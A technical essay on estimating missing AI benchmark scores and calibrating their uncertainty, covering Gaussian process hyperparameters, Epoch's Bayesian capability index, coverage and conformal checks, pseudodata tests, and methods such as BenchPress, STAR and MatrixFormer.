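Suppose two models are one unit of capability apart and each has a standardised score of 1 on the same benchmark. The marginal likelihood of these scores depends only on the total variance of a reported score and the covariance between the two scores. Many pairs of noise variance and length scale give a total variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. The table shows three such pairs and what each implies for a third model halfway between the other two.

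| Noise variance | Length scale | Estimate for the third model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.10 ± 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.84 ± 0.36 |
| 0.4 | infinite | 0.75 ± 0.39 |

The differences between models are all real in the first row and all noise in the last, where every model has the same true performance. The likelihood is identical in all three rows, yet the error bar in the last row is more than twice as wide as in the first.

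Larger data sets rarely produce an exact tie, but they can produce a near tie. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) notes that when there are few measurements, short and long length scales often both explain the data, so using the values that maximise the likelihood can give overconfident predictions. *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) describes likelihood surfaces with several peaks, and flat ridges along which different combinations of hyperparameters have similar likelihoods. The highest peak can also be hard to find. In *How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?* (2021), only a few runs of an optimiser reached it from many different starting points.

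Repeated tests would distinguish the three rows in the example, because the covariance between two independent runs of one model on one benchmark equals the variance of true performance, which is 1.0, 0.7 or 0.6 in those rows. Analysts can also calculate the sampling error from the number of questions and enter it as known, leaving only the rest of the noise to estimate.

Even unlimited noise-free data can't always determine a kernel's hyperparameters. *Convergence of Gaussian Process Regression with Estimated Hyper-parameters* (Teckentrup, 2019) discusses this problem for Matérn kernels, a family that includes rougher alternatives to the RBF kernel. In a bounded region of up to three dimensions, such data can't determine their variance and length scale separately. For the roughest common version in one dimension, the data determine only the ratio of the two. Teckentrup also proves that the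 GP's predictions still converge on the true function as measurements fill the region. This is a reason to trust the predictions in well-covered regions, but less of a reason to trust the error bars, because setting the variance close to zero makes them vanish without improving the predictions. Score tables also tend to expand to stronger models and harder benchmarks, so their measurements don't simply become denser in a fixed region, as the proof assumes.

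### Maximising, cross-validating and averaging

The most common method is to take the hyperparameters that maximise the marginal likelihood and treat them as exact. Lalchand, Burt and colleagues (2022) warn in *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* that this can give severely biased estimates and understate the uncertainty of predictions.

A simpler problem shows roughly how much coverage is lost by treating estimated variances as exact. Suppose an analyst estimates the mean and variance of a benchmark's scores by maximum likelihood, and allows for uncertainty in the mean but not in the variance. If the scores are Gaussian, nominal 95% intervals for the next score contain it 93% of the time with 20 scores and 85% of the time with five. A typical benchmark in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table has about 20 scores, but fitting a GP requires estimating more than one variance from them.

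The analyst can instead add a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ and maximise $\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)$. This rules out absurd values, such as a noise variance of zero. But the result is still a single set of hyperparameters, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about $\theta$. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) describes this as approximating the whole posterior by one point.

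Cross-validation hides scores and chooses the hyperparameters that predict them best. For a GP with a fixed mean of zero, leaving out one score at a time needs no refitting. The prediction error for score $i$ and the variance of that prediction are

$$y_i-\mu_{-i}=\frac{[C^{-1}\mathbf{y}]_i}{[C^{-1}]_{ii}},\qquad v_{-i}=\frac{1}{[C^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

In the example with scores of 1 and −1 on near-copies, each score misses its prediction from the other by 3.5 standard deviations.

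The marginal likelihood can also be written as a chain of predictions, with the first score predicted from no data, the second from the first, and so on. It therefore includes many predictions made from very little data. Cross-validation predicts each score from all the others, which is closer to filling gaps in a table. It also avoids the main flaw of the physicists' coverage loss, namely checking intervals on the points used to fit the GP.

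This check's weak point is the choice of which scores to hide. If an analyst hides individual scores at random, the same lab's other scores stay in the data, so a GP whose kernel has absorbed the lab's bias will still predict the hidden ones well. Hiding all of a source's scores is a harder test, but most tables have few sources.

The fully Bayesian method, which Fowlie and Li used, averages the predictions from every plausible $\theta$, weighting each by $p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$. The final variance is the average of the separate variances plus the variance of the separate estimates. If the three rows in the table above are equally probable before seeing the data, the combined estimate is 0.90 ± 0.36. This method takes more computation, and its posterior is no longer Gaussian.

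Averaging also leaves a choice to the analyst. If the analyst rules out a noise variance of zero and drops the first row, the estimate becomes 0.80 ± 0.38. We can't tell from the scores which prior is right, because the likelihood is the same in every row. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) states that where data are rare, the assumption about uncertainty determines the answer.

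### The priors in Epoch's index

The ECI faces the same problem, although it isn't a GP, and Epoch states its priors openly. Alexander Barry of Epoch had produced a Bayesian version of the index by August 2026. In November, Álvarez and Barry (2026) presented the change to Epoch's official method in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. They say the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

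Capability and difficulty have flat priors between −50 and 50 on the scale used for fitting. The benchmarks' noise levels $\sigma_b$ come from a shared distribution whose median and spread the fit also estimates:

$$\sigma_b\sim\text{LogNormal}(\ln\sigma_{\text{median}},\tau_\sigma),\qquad \sigma_{\text{median}}\sim\text{LogNormal}(\ln 0.1,\,0.5).$$

The second distribution is a hyperprior, a prior on the numbers that define another prior. Under it, scores near 50% on a typical benchmark probably have a noise of 4 to 23 points, with a median of 10. Partial pooling gives a benchmark with few scores a noise level close to the shared median. Epoch AI treats slopes similarly and makes no assumption about how capability depends on release date, developer or computing power.

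The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch lowers perfect scores to 0.999. This seemingly technical choice has the effect of a weight. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it affects the index. Under the noise formula with $\sigma_b=0.1$, moving the limit from 0.999 to 0.9999 would make a single perfect score 16 times stronger as evidence for an expected score of 95% over one of 90%, even though no model's answers would have changed.

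Epoch runs the sampler as four chains and accepts a fit only if they agree closely, which shows that the computation has worked. But its *Methodology* does not report how often the 90% intervals contain hidden scores.

### A capability index with four axes

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, had trouble with sparse data when it added people to an index of the same kind. It entered groups such as average humans and domain experts as extra rows of the score table. With a single capability axis and all 38 benchmarks, average humans ranked above domain experts. The average humans' scores came mostly from common-sense tests that are easy for people and hard for AI models, while many of the experts' scores came from difficult science tests. After the lab filled some empty cells with guesses, most of the expert groups moved above the average humans. For its main analysis, the lab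 dropped eight benchmarks instead.

In late summer 2026 the lab extended the index to four axes, with a beta noise model that followed Barry's. Each test-taker $m$, whether an AI model or a group of people, has four abilities $\theta_{mk}$, and the expected score on benchmark $b$ is

$$c_b+(1-c_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4}\lambda_{bk}\,\theta_{mk}-\delta_b\Big),$$

where $c_b$ is the guessing floor, $\delta_b$ the difficulty, and $\lambda_{bk}$, which is always positive, the extent to which the benchmark depends on skill $k$. Because the skills add up, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but that fit did not converge.

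Only 6% of the cells had scores. The average test-taker had about six scores, and the fit had to estimate four abilities from them. Without further assumptions, repeated runs converged on two different sets of axes, so the lab added two priors. The first strictly orders the human groups, so that domain experts, for example, are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The second is softer, and favors fits in which each release in a model family improves on the one before, by more when the gap between releases is longer.

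The table compares the versions. The last column shows the total log probability density each version assigns to left-out scores, minus the final version's total, so lower numbers mean worse predictions.

| Version | Runs | Different sets of axes found | Predictive score relative to final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | 10 | 1 | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Three axes, both priors | 12 | 2 | −191 ± 14 |
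| Four axes, no ordering priors | 12 | 2 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 12 | 2 | −109 ± 17 |
| Four axes, both priors | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The evidence for more than one axis is strong. The human ordering on its own did not measurably change predictions, and the runs agreed on the axes only after the lab added the expectation about model families. The lab named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

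Even then, four of the ten runs ended in a second mode, a separate peak of the posterior. This mode has the same axes but places the human groups differently, on average 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis. It also moves 18 small or old AI models. The two modes fit the scores equally well. Under the majority mode, the best AI models had probably passed average humans in fluid intelligence by August 2026, and they would pass a committee of domain experts on the agentic axis by mid-2027. Under the second mode, the best AI models were still below average humans in fluid intelligence and would soon pass every human group on the agentic axis. The choice of mode moves the forecast dates by a few months to years.

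The lab's headline forecasts use only the six of ten runs that ended in the majority mode. But that doesn't mean the mode has a 60% probability, because where a run ends depends partly on where it starts and on how easily the sampler moves between modes. A full average over the posterior would weight each mode by its probability, and the forecast intervals would have to span both modes.

The prior about model families needs the same caution. It is reasonable because new releases are usually better, but it means that some of the progress in the index is assumed. On the legacy axis, nobody had run the eight most characteristic benchmarks on a frontier model, so the positions of recent models there come from the prior. The lab left that axis out of its forecasts.

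### Coverage, sharpness and the probability integral transform

Coverage, the share of hidden scores that fall inside their intervals, is the simplest measure of calibration, but an overall figure can conceal serious miscalibration in some cells. If 90% of the cells have 99% coverage and the other 10% have 59%, overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%.

This can easily happen when every interval has the same width. Suppose the newest models make up a tenth of the cells and their prediction errors are 3.1 times as large as those for the rest. The single width that gives 95% coverage overall then produces almost exactly those two figures. Analysts therefore have to count coverage separately for groups such as labs, old and new benchmarks, and weak and strong models.

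Coverage estimates from small groups are imprecise. With 20 hidden scores, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, even if the misses are independent. The error is larger if the scores come from one lab and share an offset, because many of them may miss together.

Coverage also doesn't measure how useful an interval is. For the target benchmark in the earlier example, the 90% interval is ±1.64 with no scores at all, ±1.06 with a score on A, and ±0.94 with scores on A, B and C. All three have correct coverage, but the last is the narrowest, or sharpest. The aim is to make intervals as sharp as possible without losing coverage. The log predictive score in the lab's comparison reflects both sharpness and coverage, because a benchmark score gets a high density only if the prediction is narrow and close to it.

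The probability integral transform (PIT) checks every interval width at once. For each score, it is the predicted probability of a result at or below the one observed:

$$u_i=F_i(y_i),$$

where $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution of the prediction. If the predictions are calibrated, the values of $u_i$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Intervals that are too narrow put too many values near the ends, and intervals that are too wide put too many in the middle. A slope towards one end means that the predictions are biased.

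The PIT histogram for the four-axis index has a bulge in the middle, so the lab concludes that its intervals are wider than the data require, which would be a safer error than making them too narrow. However, a bulge also appears if the predictions were fitted to the same scores that they are checked against. In a linear model that estimates four numbers from six scores with flat priors, a typical score lies less than half as far from its prediction as the predictive distribution implies, even when the model is exactly right. Leaving each score out of the fit before calculating its PIT avoids this problem. A bulge in the histogram of all scores can also hide a group whose intervals are too narrow, just as overall coverage can.

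Vehtari (2026), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, warns that common graphical checks can mislead when their assumptions don't match the data, and recommends testing whether the data are discrete or bounded before choosing a plot. A benchmark with 89 tasks and one attempt at each can produce only 90 different scores, and perfect scores cluster at exactly 100%. A smooth curve drawn through such data can hide that cluster or show scores above 100%.

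### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from past errors, so it doesn't need a correct kernel or noise model. The analyst hides $n$ scores, predicts them from the rest, and sorts the absolute errors. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, the half-width of the interval is the error with rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 hidden scores, the half-width of a 90% interval is the 90th smallest error.

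The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new error and the $n$ old ones are equally likely to occur in any order. With $n = 99$, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. The guarantee holds however good or bad the predictions are, but poor predictions produce wide intervals.

An analyst can combine the method with a GP by dividing each error by the GP's predicted standard deviation before sorting. If the 90th of 99 standardised errors is 2.3, compared with about 1.645 for a Gaussian, every 90% interval has to be 1.4 times as wide. Cells with little evidence still get wider intervals than cells with a lot, and the overall coverage is right.

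Zeng and Papailiopoulos's intervals work in much the same way. A model stronger than any in the table probably violates the exchangeability condition. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cells, so it is consistent with the split between 99% and 59%.

Separate intervals for each group would fix this but need enough data in each. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 past errors, and with exactly 19, the largest of them sets its width. If the next score comes from a lab that isn't in the table, that lab has to be exchangeable with the past labs, so a 95% guarantee would need at least 19 earlier labs, however many scores each had published.

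### A pseudodata test for score tables

Hidden scores can't show coverage in cells that nobody has tested, and they are only noisy reports of the true values. Pseudodata (artificial data generated from a known truth) avoid both problems. A test for score tables could run as follows.

1. Keep the real table's layout: which cells have scores, which source reported each one, and how many questions it rests on.
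2. Draw abilities, difficulties and slopes from a fit to the real table, so that strong models stay in the rows of strong models. Draw a new offset for each source.
3. Work out the true score in every cell, apply the source's offset on the logit scale, and draw the number of correct answers at random.
4. Run the complete procedure on these scores, including the estimation of hyperparameters and any rule that excludes models.
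5. Compare the intervals with the true scores, in empty cells as well as filled ones, and count coverage by lab, benchmark age and model strength.
6. Repeat this a few hundred times.

The layout matters because the gaps aren't random. Uneven gaps led to average humans outranking experts, and a simulation that removed cells at random would probably miss that problem. The second step matters for the same reason. If the simulation gave high ability to a model from 2022, the table would contain a strong model with scores only on old, easy benchmarks, which the real fit doesn't have to handle.

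The number of simulated tables limits how precisely a lab's coverage can be estimated. All of a lab's scores in one table share an offset, so its cells may all be covered or all missed. In that extreme case, the coverage estimate from 200 tables has a standard error of 1.5 points, no matter how many cells the lab has.

A simpler version of this check draws everything from the priors, including the hyperparameters. Exact Bayesian intervals must then have the right coverage on average, so a shortfall points to a programming error, a sampler that missed part of the posterior, or an approximation such as treating estimated hyperparameters as exact. This is a useful check on the software, but it is not evidence that the model describes real benchmarks.

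### Breaking the fitted model on purpose

A more demanding test is to generate data that violate the model's assumptions. The table lists some violations supported by evidence or a plausible mechanism in earlier sections, along with the cells where coverage is likely to worsen most.

| What the simulated data contain | What the fitted model assumes | Where coverage should fall most |
|---|---|---|
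| An offset for each source | Independent errors | Models tested by only one source |
| Labs with different specialities | One set of correlations for all labs | Untested benchmarks outside a lab's speciality |
| Faulty questions that cap scores at 95% | A ceiling of 100% | Strong models on old benchmarks |
| A new generation that has improved on everything | A constant mean | The newest models |
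| Developers who publish the best of ten attempts | One attempt | Scores that only developers report |

Suppose the stated error includes only a sampling error of 2 points, but the true error also includes a harness effect with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the figure Messing found for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The total error is then $\sqrt{2^2+3.5^2}=4.0$ points, twice the stated error, and nominal 95% intervals contain the truth only 67% of the time. The table gives the coverage for other ratios of total to stated error, assuming Gaussian errors with no bias.

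| True error divided by stated error | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 67% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% | 49% |

Selective reporting has a different pattern. Suppose a developer publishes the best of ten attempts with independent errors. The usual 95% interval around the published score then contains the true score only if none of the ten was more than 1.96 standard deviations too high, which has a probability of $0.975^{10}$, or 78%. When the interval misses, the published score is too high, so widening the interval on both sides extends the upper end unnecessarily.

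Tests like these show which violations matter. If realistic source offsets reduce coverage from 95% to 93%, the analyst can reasonably leave them out of the model, but if coverage falls to 67%, the model needs a term for them. The analyst still has to choose which violations to simulate and how large to make them, so problems that nobody has thought of go untested.

### Calibrated models with different weights

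Pseudodata test whether the fitting procedure recovers a truth that the analyst has specified. Real held-out scores test the model itself, because they can contain problems that nobody anticipated. Both tests are needed, because a procedure can pass every simulation and still fail on real scores if the simulation's assumptions were wrong. It can also predict real held-out scores well by reproducing a bias that all of a lab's scores share, and only a simulation would show this error, because its true values are known.

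Two GPs can pass both tests and still give the benchmarks different weights. Suppose one GP predicts the target benchmark from A alone and the other predicts it from the near-copy B alone. Each gives the benchmark it uses a weight of 0.73 and the other benchmark zero. Both GPs are perfectly calibrated and equally sharp, with a posterior variance of 0.418. For a model that scores 1 on A and 0.4 on B, the first estimate is 0.73 and the second is 0.29.

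A GP that uses both benchmarks is slightly sharper, with a variance of 0.376, so it would have a better log predictive score given enough data. But the expected advantage is small compared with the variation from one score to the next. An analyst would need about 180 hidden scores on the target for the difference to reach two standard errors, and a typical benchmark has about 20 in total.

The disagreement can be larger when statistical models extrapolate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Four shapes of growth fitted the data equally well. The linear version gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for the date when AI models can complete tasks that would take a person 125 years, while the quadratic version gave July 2028 to March 2032.

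## How well missing benchmark scores can be predicted

Testing whether real benchmark scores are predictable requires real data, not artificial data. The most direct evidence comes from BenchPress, the method Zeng and Papailiopoulos built to predict missing scores in their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give conflicting figures for how many of the scores come from the model's own provider. In one place they write that roughly half come from outside the provider, and in another that roughly four in five come from the provider's own materials. Neither figure is safe to rely on until someone recounts the scores, which anyone can do because each record in the released data includes its source.

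### From a sparse table to a prediction

BenchPress fills the empty cells in four steps.

1. Convert each percentage score to a logit, after moving scores of 0% and 100% slightly inwards. Ratings such as Elo keep their own scale.
2. Subtract each benchmark's average and divide by its standard deviation, using only the known scores.
3. Give each model $m$ two numbers, $u_{m1}$ and $u_{m2}$, and each benchmark $b$ two numbers, $v_{b1}$ and $v_{b2}$. The predicted standardised score is
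$$\hat x_{mb}=\bar x_m+u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2},$$
where $\bar x_m$ is the model's average standardised score.
4. Reverse the first two steps to get a percentage.

The formula that Zeng and Papailiopoulos give also has an overall level and an offset for each benchmark, but the second step makes both zero. The fit looks for the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{known }(m,b)}\big(x_{mb}-\hat x_{mb}\big)^2+0.1\Big(\sum_m\lVert\mathbf{u}_m\rVert^2+\sum_b\lVert\mathbf{v}_b\rVert^2\Big).$$

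BenchPress holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and finds each model's two numbers with a small regression. It then holds the models' numbers fixed and solves for the benchmarks' numbers. It repeats these two steps, then averages the results from ten random starting points.

Suppose the known scores on a benchmark average 0.4 logits (60%), with a standard deviation of 1. A model that is usually 0.8 standard deviations above average gets a prediction of 1.2 logits, or 77%. If the two factors add 0.3 because the model is good at this kind of task, the prediction rises to 1.5 logits, or 82%.

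Like other factorisations, this one matches a Gaussian process (GP) when the benchmarks' numbers are held fixed. The GP has a rank-2 linear kernel and the same noise variance, 0.1, for every score. Results on USAMO 2025, a mathematics olympiad with 6 problems, therefore count as equally reliable as results on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. BenchPress also has no source offsets, and the factorisation itself gives no error bars.

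Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two factors because adding more made predictions of hidden scores worse. The first factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks depend on it in the same direction. The second separates long-context and coding benchmarks from agentic search and competition mathematics. In blocks of the table with no missing scores, two factors explain more than 90% of the variance, but these blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks and only 6 models, so it could not show more than five factors. Smola needed eight components to explain 90% of the variance in his pooled leaderboards, so two may be the most a sparse table can support.

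### Accuracy on hidden scores

To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. The average model has 31 scores, so about 15 were left to predict from. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 when guessing each benchmark's average. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

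BenchPress also did well on tables built from other collections. Its median error was 2.9 points on the Every Eval Ever repository, where guessing each benchmark's median gave an error of 7.0. Its median error was also 2.9 on Stanford's HELM results, but guessing the medians there gave an error of only 4.1.

GPT-5.5 can make similar predictions from the scores of the five most similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names of models and benchmarks in the prompt, and 4.7 without them. The names may help because GPT-5.5 can use them to identify what a benchmark tests, or because it has memorised the score. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

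BenchPress ranked pairs of models correctly on a benchmark 83.8% of the time, and 92.1% of the time when their true scores differed by at least five points. Such pairs make up 77% of the total, and many are easy, such as a frontier model against one with a billion parameters. These figures imply that BenchPress ranked only about 56% of the closer pairs correctly, which is not much better than chance. This estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks. Someone choosing between two leading models will often face a gap of less than five points.

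### New models and a flattering median

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also simulated 27 model releases, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each release, BenchPress predicted the new model's missing scores using only a few of its known scores and the scores of models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

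These figures understate the method's error because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. The typical model in this test had 34 scores, so with ten known, 29% of its errors were zero by definition. The effect is strongest for models with few scores. With ten known, the reported median error is 0.5 points for Grok 3 Beta, which had 21 scores, and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79. If the errors on hidden scores are roughly Gaussian, their median for a typical model was about 6.0 points with five known scores and 4.6 with ten.

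The same rule applies to another headline result, that five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) predict the rest of a model's scores to within 3.93 points. At most 16% of the scores were known in that test, so the zeros matter less. However, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same scores they tested them on, and they recommend repeating the selection for any new table.

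The error was 4.55 points when only cheap benchmarks were allowed. The longer list of cheap choices includes two editions of AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems. Zeng and Papailiopoulos explain that the second edition averages out noise rather than measuring anything new, as the near-duplicate benchmark B did for A in the earlier GP example.

### What made predictions better or worse

BenchPress was more accurate on benchmarks with many known scores and on those that another benchmark tracked closely. It was less accurate on benchmarks where models' scores varied widely. It predicted scores better for reasoning models, high-scoring models, and models with many known scores or a close peer in the table. Its predictions were also better when the other models in the table were recent.

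Removing all other benchmarks in the same category made no significant difference, so the category labels people use when they set weights by hand seem to add little here. Removing the developer's other models also had no significant effect at a threshold of $p<0.01$, but one of the two $p$-values was 0.011, so this is weak evidence that developers' habits don't matter.

Many of the strong correlations between benchmarks in this table may be accidental. The typical benchmark's strongest correlation with any other is 0.97 in absolute value, but a pair needed only five models in common to count, and each benchmark had up to 132 possible partners. Two unrelated benchmarks that share five models will have a correlation above 0.95 in absolute value about one time in 75, so a search through 100 such partners would usually find at least one. The correlation of 0.99 between GDPval (a test of professional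 work) and WideSearch (a test of web search) rests on five frontier models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn about it.

### Which predictions to trust

In BenchPress, a separate small neural network estimates how far off each prediction is likely to be. It uses how much different prediction methods disagree about the cell and how much relevant data the table contains. The median error was 1.83 points on the 20% of cells with the lowest estimated error, and 3.10 points on the 60% with the lowest estimated error.

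The network can identify safer predictions, but those may not be the most useful ones. Benchmarks on which models have similar scores are easier to predict, and the trusted fifth probably includes many of them. If every model scores between 94% and 97% on a benchmark, an error of 1.8 points is more than half the range.

The network's estimates also set the widths of BenchPress's conformal intervals. The table shows the full widths in points.

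| Information used | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among methods | 19.4 | 27.4 | 36.4 |
| Amount of relevant data | 20.4 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Both | 19.6 | 27.0 | 35.4 |

A 90% interval that uses both kinds of information extends about 13.5 points either side of the prediction. If the errors were Gaussian with a median size of 4.6 points, it would extend only 11.3. A 95% interval extends 17.7 points, compared with 13.5 for Gaussian errors. Large misses are therefore more common than the median error suggests, and nominal 95% Gaussian intervals scaled to match the median error would contain only about 90% of the scores.

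Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 80% intervals on 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each. The intervals contained the actual score 79.8% to 80.0% of the time, whether 5 or 20 of the benchmark's other scores were known. Their median width fell from 32 points with 5 known scores to 23 with 20. This shows good calibration only on average and only on benchmarks with many scores. The test doesn't measure coverage separately for each lab or for strong models, so it can't rule out the split between 99% and 59% coverage described earlier.

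### Probabilistic matrix factorisation

Unlike BenchPress, which finds one best set of factors, probabilistic matrix factorisation draws many plausible sets, so each missing score gets a range of predictions. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, applied it to 108 models that accept images and text, on 176 datasets. They ran the tests themselves, which avoids conflicts between sources, and then hid scores at random. The root-mean-square error on accuracy was 7.3 points with 20% hidden and 15.9 with 90% hidden. With more than 90% hidden, the method could do worse than simple averages.

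One of their experiments combines two estimates of a model's accuracy on a dataset, one from the factorisation and one from running the model on a random 10% of the questions. It compares weighting the two estimates equally with weighting them based on uncertainty.

| Estimate | Root-mean-square error in points |
|---|---|
| Factorisation alone | 7.4 |
| Random 10% of questions alone | 15.2 |
| Equal average of the two | 8.5 |
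| Weights based on the factorisation's uncertainty | 6.9 |

Weighting the two estimates by their uncertainty gave a better result than the factorisation alone, but weighting them equally gave a worse one. The same was true for two other ways of choosing the questions. On datasets scored by text similarity instead of accuracy, the two weightings did about equally well. These results are encouraging for evidential weights, but the two estimates differ so much in quality that many unequal weights would have beaten the equal average.

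Zhao and colleagues also used the uncertainty to decide which tests to run next. Testing the most uncertain cells first improved the other predictions faster than testing random ones. This method requires only that the uncertainties be in roughly the right order, so doubling every standard deviation would lead to the same choices. Its success is therefore not evidence that the uncertainties are calibrated, and the main experiments don't measure coverage.

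In a smaller experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran one model on 27 tasks under seven settings, which differed in the prompt, the image quality or the method for choosing output words. They compared giving each setting its own row in the table, as if it were a different model, with describing the setting through extra features. Separate rows gave more accurate predictions in 11 of 14 comparisons. A GP could also use separate rows, with a kernel that estimates how similar they are, if publishers reported their settings.

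### STAR

*STAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines matrix factorisation with written information about models and benchmarks. Its table covers 285 models and 28 benchmarks from the OpenCompass evaluation platform. The test used the 194 models released before January 2025 to predict hidden scores for the 91 newer ones. In the hardest version, only one or two scores per new model were known.

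Plain factorisation had a mean error of 8.2 points in that version. Adding features from documents about the models and benchmarks reduced the error to 6.5. A language model then read the documents, compared similar models and adjusted the predictions, reducing the error to 5.7. So written information helps when there are very few scores, even though text alone predicts scores poorly.

STAR's final prediction is $\hat R+c\,\Delta$, where $\hat R$ is the statistical prediction, $\Delta$ is the language model's adjustment and $c$ is the language model's confidence, between 0 and 1. The factorisation's standard deviation influences $c$, but the final prediction has no interval, and none of the study's eight accuracy measures tests coverage. The standard deviation also covers only uncertainty about the expected score, not the noise in reported scores. STAR therefore does not replace hand-set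 weights with calibrated uncertainty, because $c$ is still a judgment, though one made by a language model.

### Correcting predictions with a few real answers

Corrections like AIPW, which adjust predictions using a new model's answers to a random sample of questions, can also give valid intervals even when the predictions are poor.

If the model answers 50 questions from a large benchmark and gets 70% right, the standard error is 6.5 points. When the predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the actual results, the best correction of this kind reduces the standard error to about 5.2 points. Worse predictions would make the interval wider without biasing the estimate. The correction doesn't help with an empty cell.

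### MatrixFormer

A neural network can also learn to fill gaps in tables by training on artificial ones. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a network called MatrixFormer on more than a million artificial tables. Given a new table, it outputs a probability distribution for every missing cell without further fitting. The artificial tables act as its prior, because they determine which patterns its predictions favor.

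Saha and colleagues compared it with Smola's Gaussian predictor on four of his score tables. They hid the scores of a tenth of the models at a time, revealed any they had on 15 chosen benchmarks, and predicted the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error in standard deviations of each benchmark's scores.

| Score table | Cells filled | Gaussian predictor | MatrixFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
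| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.271 | 0.290 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 77% | 0.401 | 0.405 |
| Nine leaderboards pooled | 31% | 0.717 | 0.608 |
| Early BenchPress table | 34% | 1.179 | 0.907 |

The Gaussian predictor was as good or better on the two fuller tables and clearly worse on the two sparse ones. On the early BenchPress table, it was about as accurate as guessing each benchmark's average.

Smola's predictor did worse on the pooled leaderboards partly because of a single split of the data. Without that split, the errors were 0.637 and 0.602. In that split, one of the chosen benchmarks had only two scores among the known models, and a hidden model's score was 15 standard deviations above the average of those two. Smola's predictor uses the same small noise constant for every benchmark, so it treated this score as nearly exact. A GP that estimated noise separately for each benchmark and pooled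 information across benchmarks would probably have given the score less weight.

Saha and colleagues tested MatrixFormer's point predictions on these tables but left testing its predicted distributions for future work. Those distributions may be too narrow for published benchmark results, because most of the artificial tables contain little or no measurement noise and none are generated with errors shared by scores from the same source.

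### What this means for Gaussian processes

None of the twelve methods that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared was a GP with source terms, so BenchPress's success isn't evidence for or against one. It does show that published scores have enough common structure for a GP to use. Judging by the results for both BenchPress and Smola's predictor, a GP for published scores should probably start with a low-rank kernel, because estimating a separate correlation for every pair of benchmarks works on full tables but fails on sparse ones.

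There is much less evidence about source offsets. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress predicts the score extrapolated from the public record, which may differ from the score a controlled test would give. Testing a method on hidden published scores can't reveal this difference, because a method that reproduces a developer's bias predicts that developer's scores well.

Testing on published scores would also overstate how often a method's intervals contain the true score. Suppose a method predicts published scores with a standard error of 5 points, and those scores contain source offsets with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two errors are independent, the method's standard error relative to the true score is $\sqrt{5^2+4^2}=6.4$ points. Its 90% intervals would contain 90% of the published scores but only 80% of the true ones.

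### A comparison on fresh test runs

No published study appears to have fitted a GP, a low-rank model and a set of hand-set weights to the same multi-source table and checked all three against new controlled runs. Such a study could compare four methods:

- a GP with a low-rank kernel, a noise variance for each score, an offset for each source and a term for each lab;
- the same GP without the source offsets;
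- BenchPress with its conformal intervals;
- a rule with weights that experienced evaluators write down in advance, both for conflicting reports and for the benchmarks used to predict a missing one, with intervals based on past errors.

The August 2026 version of the BenchPress data would be a good starting point. It contains 8,713 main scores and 2,756 alternative reports that BenchPress doesn't use. The GP and the hand-set rule should both have access to the alternative reports, since these contain most of the information about how sources differ.

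After all the predictions are final, an independent evaluator would choose cells at random, including empty ones, and run those tests several times with a published prompt and harness. Some of the models should be newer and stronger than any in the table. The evaluator's setup would have its own quirks, so repeating some tests with a second harness would help show whether the same method still predicts best.

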